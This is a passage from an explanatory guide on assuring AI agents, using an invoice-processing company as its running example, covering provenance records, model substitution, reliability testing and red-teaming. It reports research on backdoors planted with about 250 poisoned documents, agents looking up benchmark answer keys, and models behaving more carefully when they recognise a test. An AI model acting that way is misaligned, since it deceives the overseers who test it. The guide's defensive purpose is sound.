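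A hash doesn't show who produced a file, so developers add a digital signature. The signer has two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The recipient's software calculates the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. It identifies the signer only if the recipient got the public key from a reliable source and nobody has stolen the private key.

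Checking a hash or signature does not show whether the contents are true, useful or safe. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on malicious text and then signs it, the signature will pass every check. The same is true if the model is bad at reading invoices. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes recording hashes or signatures at several points between the data's source and the model. An auditor can then work out between which two points the data changed, but data that was bad at the source will pass at every point.

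### What developers disclose about training

Only the developer can say what went into a model. In principle, it could record every website it copied, the date, the licence and the rules it used to filter the text. Buyers mostly get a system card, which is the developer's published report on a model and the software and safeguards around it. The older model card covers the model alone and is mainly for data scientists. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, divide a system card into intended use, model and data details, test results, and known limitations.

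OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards. Microsoft publishes similar documents called Transparency Notes, and Google concentrates on model cards. The documents follow no common format, so buyers can't easily compare them, and developers write them about their own products. The invoice company would get the most use from the sections on known weaknesses and on uses the developer advises against, which it can add directly to its failure analysis.

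The European Union's AI Act has gone further on training data by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The requirement took effect in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and whether the developer used licensed, user or machine-generated data. A newspaper could use such a summary to find out whether a developer had copied its site, but a list of large domains is too coarse for an adopter worried about malicious text.

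Voluntary disclosure seems to have got worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the questions and added companies that had never taken part. But most companies scored in both years also lost points, with Meta down 29 and Mistral down 37.

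Scores varied widely around the average, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better than those that sell to consumers, so an adopter that cares about training records has some choice. However, the index measures disclosure, not quality. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports also scored considerably higher than those that did not. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, which makes good published results harder to interpret.

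The records that developers rely on can be poor. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted over 70% of licences. A developer could not have compiled an accurate list of licences from those sites. The audit is now three years old and concerned legal rights rather than safety.

### How few documents it takes to poison a model

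Data poisoning means adding malicious material to training data to change how the model behaves. One form creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data. That would make large models fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

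Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also varied the amount of clean text in some runs and repeated each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

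The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. An attack counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 training tokens.

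Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. If the invoice company fine-tunes a model on its past invoices, it should therefore record where each batch came from, because a large volume of clean data may not offset a few bad examples.

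Souly and colleagues tested narrow backdoors, such as one that makes a model produce gibberish. That is easy to measure but of little use to a thief, and training an agent to divert payments in particular circumstances might take more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are probably much larger. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The study undermines the argument that a large training set dilutes the danger, but it gives no reason to think that any commercial model contains a backdoor.

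It also limits what an adopter could learn from a perfect training record. Nobody at the invoice company could find 250 documents in a list of billions, and ordinary tests would not contain the trigger. Roesner and Kohno's *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) found that poisoned practice tasks could sometimes lead self-rewriting coding agents to produce insecure code on later, unpoisoned tasks. Thompson's compiler passed on its back door in much the same way.

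### Weights, components and bills of materials

If a developer publishes a model's weights, an adopter can check its copy by calculating the files' hashes and comparing them with those the developer has signed. It can keep that copy for as long as it likes, and the developer can't change it. The adopter then controls which version it uses, but it may still know little about the model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues report that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, had more than 1.7 million models by mid-2025 and that over half of its repositories had incomplete documentation. For a poorly documented model, a matching hash confirms that the adopter has the file the developer signed, but doesn't supply the missing information.

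A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a product and their versions. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a common package, because a company with the list can quickly check whether it is affected. A bill of materials for AI would add the model, the datasets and their origins. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for these, but developers can leave the training data field blank.

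Official advice is less developed for AI SBOMs than for ordinary ones. In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations buying agents to consult US documents on ordinary SBOMs. For AI SBOMs, they only list a G7 paper as further reading. Sidhpurwala and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the standards for recording data provenance were still unfinished. A buyer can reasonably demand a list of the software packages around the model, but will probably meet more resistance, or get blank fields, when it asks about the training data.

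The tools an agent uses need a separate list. The six agencies warn of "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one, or a very similar name. They also say that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. They recommend that adopters keep a registry of outside components and allow an agent to use only approved versions of approved tools. For the invoice agent, the list would cover the mailbox connector, the PDF text extractor, the purchasing database and the payment system. Some tools download new packages while running, so the company should also block or record those downloads.

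The adopter can keep its most complete records on the documents the agent reads. The agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. For each draft payment, the company could store the sender and time of the email, a hash of the attachment, and the version of the supplier record the agent consulted. If an invoice later turns out to contain hidden instructions, staff can find every payment the agent prepared after reading it.

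### Whether the supplier serves the model it names

Suppliers usually offer closed models through an API, an interface that receives requests from the customer's software. Each request names either a snapshot, which is supposed to be one fixed version of a model, or an alias, which points to whichever version the supplier currently recommends. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026). A company that used this alias would have changed models repeatedly without editing its own software.

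Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, and seven published numerical safety results. Only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Only Anthropic named the fixed version it had evaluated, but some of its figures came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published evaluation.

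GPT-5 is one of the better-documented models in the sample. OpenAI's system card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A buyer can't tell from the card which snapshot produced the results. One person scored the sample, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The counts cover what suppliers disclose, and do not suggest that any of the nine serves the wrong model.

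The same model name can also refer to different things at different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September, 143 days later. One host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that suppliers could do much better. An adopter without the model's files would still depend on Replicate to run the version the hash identifies.

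A supplier might also run a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for, intentionally or by mistake. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out this problem formally. The clearest evidence concerns unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested eight models from each of three resellers. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and 11 of the 24 model and reseller combinations failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

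A fingerprint that matches another model suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. The three resellers were chosen partly for their popularity, so their failure rate may not apply to the other 14, and it doesn't apply to official suppliers. The invoice company can avoid most of this risk by buying from the developer or a host that the developer acknowledges, rather than from a cheaper reseller.

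Detecting occasional substitution is harder. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method that needs only the text of the answers. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it, adjusts for settings that honest hosts commonly change, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time with 200 requests in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one set-up, it failed to detect an older version of the same model writing 10% of the answers, even with 400 requests. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% at 26 apparently honest endpoints (addresses that each serve one model).

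To use this method, the adopter needs the weights of the model it is supposed to be getting, which rules out closed models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing methods similarly assume access that customers of hosted services don't have.

### Changes that nobody announced

Detecting that a model has changed is easier than identifying the model. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities of the reply's first token. At the prices they assumed, monitoring one endpoint this way would cost 14 cents a year.

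The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, whose users might have expected the most stability. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody has confirmed the changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

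A much-cited 2023 study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that it compared explicitly different versions of the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) repeats the finding as if the version had not changed. The study shows how much an update can matter, but it does not show that OpenAI secretly changed a fixed version.

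The best-documented cases of degraded service come from a supplier's own accounts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. At first, the company found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained about its quality for six weeks in spring 2026.

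Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which the company had fixed by 20 April, and states that the API was unaffected. According to Anthropic's explanation of one change, quoted by Willison (2026), the software was supposed to clear the agent's older reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful. A customer's record of the model's version would have shown no difference, because the model had not changed.

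Changes to a system's standing instructions can have the same effect. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. The invoice company's contract should therefore require notice of changes to the instructions and the surrounding software as well as to the model.

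### A tampered supplier list

Suppose, for illustration, that the company in the invoice example has a list of 800 suppliers and their bank details, and that the agent or staff change about six entries a week. Suppose also that a thief wants to replace one account number with their own.

| How the false number gets onto the list | Record that would reveal it | Record that would not |
|---|---|---|
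| An intruder alters the stored list over the weekend | Friday's hash, kept out of the intruder's reach | The agent's log, because the agent did nothing |
| The agent edits the entry after reading a fake email | A change log that links the edit to the email | A hash of the list calculated after the edit |
| A clerk believes a fake email, and the finance manager signs the new list | None on its own, though a reviewer might question a change with only an email behind it | The hash and signature of the new list, which both pass |
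| The thief writes from the supplier's real mailbox, having stolen the password | None | The email's technical proof of origin, which is genuine |

With six legitimate changes a week, the hash of the list will differ every Monday, and staff will soon ignore a warning that always appears. A more useful program would compare the two lists line by line and check whether each difference has a log entry. A change without an entry suggests tampering. The log must be kept where the agent cannot edit it, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for agents' logs in general.

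A logged change is only as reliable as its source. The entry "Updated by agent, Tuesday, 14:02" may be accurate without showing whether the new account is genuine. The company needs to record who confirmed the account, when, and how. In the last two rows of the table, only a phone call to the supplier's old number would stop the payment. If the form has a field for this confirmation, an empty field also shows that nobody has made the call.

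None of the documents about the model would have stopped the company paying £60,000 to a thief, even if the system card, the training summary and the software list were all complete and accurate. They would be relevant if, for instance, someone had tampered with the program that extracts text from PDFs. A hash could reveal the tampering if the program's maker had published one for the genuine version.

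### If full provenance is out of reach

Provenance records have limits that might lead an organisation to ignore them. Developers keep most of their training data private, and even a complete list would be unlikely to expose 250 bad documents. Customers of closed models can't check which model answered them. A folder of certificates could also reassure the board about risks that the certificates don't cover.

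This is largely right about the model, but the adopter controls the records for the documents its agent reads, the tools the agent uses and any fine-tuning examples the adopter supplies. In the invoice example, every way of stealing the £60,000 involves a supplier list that the company owns. A change log and a weekly comparison cost little and don't require the developer's cooperation.

Restricting an agent's tools also limits the damage from a model that nobody can inspect. Removing the agent's right to edit bank details protects the company against poisoned training data as well as fake emails. Such restrictions protect less well against wrong judgements. A model with a backdoor could mark a false invoice as "matched" without exceeding its permissions, and the log would correctly show that it had read the right order. Keeping a record of an incoming invoice does not make the invoice true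 either, since a stranger may have written it.

So the company should spend most of its effort on its own records and ask the supplier for a few things it can use, including a snapshot instead of an alias, notice before the supplier retires that snapshot, and permission to run its own tests. It may need to negotiate for permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restricted benchmarking, either directly or through clauses on competing products that might cover it. A company that tests an agent on its own invoices is unlikely to be building a competing product, but it should get written permission before it signs.

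## Testing how reliably the system performs its task

Suppliers usually describe an AI system's performance with an average, such as "completes 80% of tasks". Two agents can reach that average in different ways. Suppose two invoice agents each process the same 100 invoices five times. The first handles the same 80 correctly every time and always fails on the other 20, which are handwritten. The second has an 80% chance of success on every invoice, and nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will fail. A company could use the first agent right away by sending handwritten invoices to a clerk, but it would have to check every invoice the second agent processed.

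In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University propose a measure called outcome consistency that separates these two agents. A tester runs each task several times and calculates p, the share of runs that succeed. The task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the mean over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, because the outcome never varies, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

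The first agent has p = 1 on 80 invoices and p = 0 on 20, so its consistency score is 1. The second has p = 0.8 on every invoice and scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. If its runs are independent, the probability that it handles a given invoice correctly five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the company needs to read consistency alongside accuracy.

The score also depends on how many times the tester runs each task. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs, which overstates an erratic agent's consistency, because the agent will succeed at some tasks five times by luck and those tasks count as perfectly consistent. The second agent would score about 0.49 on average in a five-run test, not 0.36. An earlier version of the formula understated consistency. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it gave 0 to every task whose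 runs disagreed, so four successes in five counted the same as a coin toss. Consistency figures from the early preprint are therefore out of date.

### Twelve measures in four groups

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
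- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The researchers used two benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a method for scoring the results. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and may change a booking or issue a refund.

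They ran each task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where they could control it. They then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and data formats the tools used. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

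| Group | What the measures cover | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but changed their order; costs varied widely, mainly on GAIA |
| Robustness (3) | How much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request | Most models coped well with faults and new formats; rewording hurt some far more than others |
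| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | Confidence matched results better in recent models; its ability to separate successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation |

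An agent that can recover from a broken tool may still fail when a request is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the effect of rewording depends on how many ways there are to do the task. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid actions. In GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. The invoice agent's work is closer to τ-bench, but its suppliers will phrase the same request in hundreds of ways.

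Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more.

### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

The researchers combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score from 0 to 1. They report safety separately, because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Across the 15 models on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

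Part of this gap arises because the scale leaves scores little room to rise. The least accurate agent failed five tasks in six and still scored 0.69, because it got credit for failing consistently and for doing nearly as well with broken tools as with working ones.

The separate measures are more informative than a single score. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency and the most accurate scored 0.85, but some agents between them in accuracy scored as low as 0.55. By contrast, scores for how well confidence matched results ranged from 0.36 to 0.93. Some parts of reliability therefore seem to have improved a great deal and others hardly at all. The sample is also small, with only 26 tasks in τ-bench, so one task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy.

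Scores also depend on the kind of work. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.89 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.79 on the other. An adopter who read only the higher score would learn little about the model's reliability on work that resembles the other benchmark.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 newer models attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. The tasks included refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and staff requests for computer access. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times running. Most of its successes therefore came from tasks it could do every time, which makes it more like the first invoice agent than the second.

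Qwen3.8-27B, a model with published weights, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, more than three-quarters of the Opus 5 figure. But it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 10.9% of the tasks, less than a quarter of the Opus 5 figure, and at least once on 89.4%. Technical reports write success at least once in 20 attempts as pass@20 and success in all 20 as pass^20, so a buyer who misreads one character could mistake 10.9% for 89.4%.

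The model with the highest average score on a coding test may not be the most consistent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 also succeeded at least once on more tasks (47 against 36), but Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 would therefore suit a user who can try several times and check the results, while Astra would suit one who needs the first attempt to be right. A model can also have a stable overall score but erratic results on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's task results varied most from run to run, but its overall score varied least because its good and bad runs cancelled out.

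Some failures recur on every attempt. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts at any task of one type, and their failures recurred when they tried again. Retrying such tasks won't help, and neither will having several copies of the same agent vote on the answer.

### Whether the agent knows when it is wrong

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 100 invoices, it should get about 80 right. Discrimination is its ability to give higher confidence to the invoices it gets right than to those it gets wrong, and an agent can have either property without the other.

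Suppose, with illustrative figures, that two agents each process ten invoices and get eight right.

| | Confidence on the eight correct invoices | Confidence on the two wrong ones | Average calibration error | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% each | 80% each | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 60% each | 50% each | 42 points | 1.0 |

To find the calibration error, a tester groups the invoices by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share the agent got right. Agent A rates every invoice at 80% and gets 80% of them right, so its error is zero. Agent B rates eight invoices at 60% and gets them all right, a gap of 40 points. It rates the other two at 50% and gets both wrong, a gap of 50 points. Averaged over the ten invoices, its error is 42 points.

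AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The tester pairs every correct invoice with every wrong one, which here makes 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct invoice has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Agent A's pairs are all ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Agent B puts all 16 pairs in the right order and scores 1. If it had given one of its wrong invoices 70% confidence instead of 50%, eight pairs would be in the wrong order and its score would drop to 0.5.

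Agent A's confidence figures match its success rate, but they don't help anyone find its two mistakes. A clerk who checked Agent B's two least confident invoices would find both of its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability with a combined measure, the Brier score, which they calculate as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent A gets 0.84 and Agent B 0.82, so Agent A scores slightly higher even though its confidence is useless for choosing what to check. A company that wants to use confidence to decide which invoices a person checks should therefore ask for the AUROC.

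The most accurate agent on the Princeton tracker had an AUROC of only 0.54. On τ-bench, nearly all the models were severely overconfident. For most of them, setting aside the tasks they were least confident about raised accuracy no more than setting aside random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Most models' confidence was somewhat more useful on GAIA, where Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

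These results apply only to confidence obtained by asking the agent after it has finished. Other methods use the model's internal signals, which customers of closed models generally can't see, or train a separate program on past successes and failures. An adopter with enough records could try training one.

### Testing the company's own work

None of these benchmarks contains the invoice company's suppliers, order numbers or rules. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The company can write the definition and the description itself in an afternoon.

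The company should count more than wrong payments as failures. A run fails if the agent drafts the right payment but also changes the supplier's address, or if it marks an invoice as matched without opening the order, even if the two happen to agree. But if the order is missing and the agent passes the invoice to a person, the company should count this as a success, because penalising it would favour agents that guess. Pan and colleagues treat stopping or asking for help as reliable behaviour when the information is insufficient.

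The tester should check the records after each run rather than the agent's closing message. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the system, so nothing in the tool calls or the final reply revealed the failure. Their software compared the final database with the required one and looked for extra changes. It started every attempt from a fresh copy of the same records so one run could not affect the next. The invoice company would need a similar copy of its purchasing and supplier databases, and a clerk to write down the correct result for each invoice before seeing what the agent did.

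The test invoices should first represent ordinary work, and the simplest way to achieve this is to draw them at random from the past year. The company can add a second set of handwritten invoices, credit notes and invoices in foreign currencies, but it should report the results for that set separately. If handwritten invoices make up 2% of real work and a third of the test, a combined average would give them too much weight to describe the system's performance on ordinary work.

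After the ordinary cases, the company can vary the conditions one at a time.

| What changes | Example (illustrative) | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The email says "please settle the attached" instead of "invoice for payment" | The same draft payment |
| Data format | The order database shows 4 March as 04/03 instead of 2026-03-04 | The same draft, or a question to staff |
| Tool fault | The order database fails to respond to one request in five | The agent tries again or leaves the invoice unmatched |
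| Missing information | The invoice has no order number | The agent asks the supplier or passes the invoice to a person |

The robustness score in the Princeton study is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If accuracy falls from 95% to 76% when the database is unreliable, the score is 0.8. The company should also compare results invoice by invoice, because an agent could stay 95% accurate after a change of wording but fail on a different 5% of invoices, and the score would still be 1.

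The company should run all these tests on a fixed snapshot of the model and record the standing instructions, the tools and their versions. Pan and colleagues advise organisations to document every change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow and to retest whatever the change affects. Staff are more likely to do this if the test set is small, perhaps 50 invoices that they can rerun in an hour. These tests cover ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not a hostile sender who chooses the worst possible input.

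### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent processes 300 invoices without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability is 5%. It is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 1%.

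A test of 300 invoices without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%, which would be almost ten failures a week for the company in the example. To lower the upper bound to one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If the company runs 60 invoices five times each, it has 300 runs but only 60 invoices. Where failures depend on the invoice, as with handwriting the agent can't read, the four repeat runs add almost no information, and the bound is about 5%. If the company instead tests 300 different invoices from ten suppliers, each with its own template, it may effectively have tested only ten cases, and the bound could be as high as 26%.

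Other mistakes invalidate the rule even when the trials are independent. If the clerk who marks the test notices only half the failures, the bound doubles. If the team adjusts the agent's instructions until it passes the same 300 invoices, the clean result partly reflects the adjustments, so the company needs fresh invoices for the final test. The bound also doesn't apply to kinds of invoice that the sample leaves out.

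More runs and more invoices answer different questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Let M be the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, τ² the variance in the true success rate between tasks, and w the average variance within a task, where a task with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the overall success rate is then:

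(τ² + w/N) / M

More runs reduce only the second term. More tasks reduce both.

Suppose the company has the budget for 1,500 runs, and the agent always succeeds on 80% of invoices and always fails on the rest. Then τ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and w is zero. Running 300 invoices five times each gives a 95% margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way, the same as running each invoice once. Running 1,500 different invoices once each gives a margin of about two points. If the agent instead has an 80% chance of success on every invoice, τ² is zero and w is 0.16, so both designs give a margin of about two points.

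If the company wants only the overall success rate, it should spend its budget on testing more invoices. But running each invoice once can't show whether the agent resembles the first or the second agent at the start of this section. A sensible plan might be to run about 100 invoices five times each and the rest once. Milletarì and Kundu also warn that extra attempts won't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

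### Why published scores mislead

Benchmarks contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher on these 26 tasks than on the full set. The agents also looked better calibrated, because some of their confident, correct answers had been marked wrong on the full set. An adopter who writes an answer key in a hurry will make similar mistakes, so a second person should review every case the agent fails before counting it as the agent's error.

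The harness, the software that gives an agent its tasks and tools and records the results, can also have flaws. When the Princeton team audited its harness for GAIA, it found three ways for agents to reach the answers. Agents could open the folder of question files, which also contained the correct answers. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name. Because many questions required web browsing, agents could also visit websites that hosted copies of the answers. The team removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common copies.

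Other faults in the same harness made agents look worse than they were. Every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because a software component was missing. The agent also had a special function for reading files in restricted folders but none for writing to them. To its credit, Princeton University published all these faults and the corrections, in more detail than most suppliers offer about their own tests.

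The invoice company could easily leak answers in the same way. Its agent can read two years of past payments, so if the test uses last year's invoices, the agent can look up what the company paid for each one. Or it may correctly report that someone has already paid the invoice, which would count as wrong under the clerk's answer key. Before the test, someone has to remove the payments for the test invoices from the copied database.

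The same model can also get very different scores with different software around it. Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, when the team replaced its own software with Anthropic's Claude Code. After also correcting some grading errors by hand, the team declared the benchmark solved. A buyer who had read the original score would have badly underestimated the model. A buyer can just as easily overestimate a model if the supplier tests it with elaborate software that the buyer won't receive. A buyer should ask which software was used around the model to produce the score and whether the product includes it.

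Small differences between published scores often mean nothing. Milletarì and Kundu cite research that found small reported improvements on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, were comparable to the noise between runs. If one supplier reports 71% and another 73%, and neither gives a margin of error or the number of runs, the scores give the company no good reason to prefer the second.

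### When the agent recognises the test

A test can mislead even if the answer key and the harness are sound, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. An AI model doesn't need a programmer to write such a rule, because it may learn to recognise tests from training data that includes the benchmark's questions and discussions of how people test models.

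The Princeton audit gives some evidence of this. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website known to host copied benchmarks and looked up the answer. An agent can only do this if it recognises that the question belongs to a benchmark, and the file paths may have helped. Its score then measures how well it finds an answer key, which will be no use with a real invoice. The audit doesn't show how often agents recognised a test without looking for the answers, or whether they followed rules more carefully when they did.

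An adopter would worry most about an agent that behaves more carefully when it notices a test, because that would hide the failures the test is meant to find. The company can remove obvious clues, such as suppliers called "Test Ltd", invoice numbers that run from 001 to 300, or a mailbox where every message arrived in the same minute. It can't settle whether the agent noticed the test by asking it.

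The company can then compare the test with real work. For a few weeks, the agent could process each day's invoices while a clerk handles them as usual, and the company would keep the agent's drafts out of the payment system. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the agent fails on 1% of invoices in the test and 4% of live ones. The agent may have recognised the test, but it is also possible that the live invoices are harder or that the answer key contains errors. Whatever the cause, the company should plan for a 4% failure rate on live invoices.

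## Testing what an attacker can make the system do

A reliability test uses a sample of ordinary work, so its failure rate is a fair estimate of how often ordinary work will go wrong, but not of how often an attack will succeed. Someone who wants the invoice company's money can email the agent a false invoice, see what happens and then write a better one. In adversarial testing, which security specialists call red-teaming, testers imitate this attacker by searching for the worst input they can find and changing their approach whenever an attempt fails.

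If a tester gets the agent to change a supplier's bank details once, that shows the failure is possible, even if the agent has handled 10,000 other invoices correctly. A success rate is harder to interpret. Suppose testers succeed in three of 300 attempts. That 1% rate applies only to those testers, that version of the agent and that amount of effort. It can't be used to predict what share of next month's invoices will fool the agent, since nearly all of them will come from honest suppliers. It also can't be used to predict how well a thief will do, because the thief may have more skill or patience than the testers.

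Failed attacks are also weaker evidence than correct invoices. The rule of three doesn't apply to them, because 300 failed attacks include only what the testers thought of, and a thief might send something else.

### How cheap attempts add up

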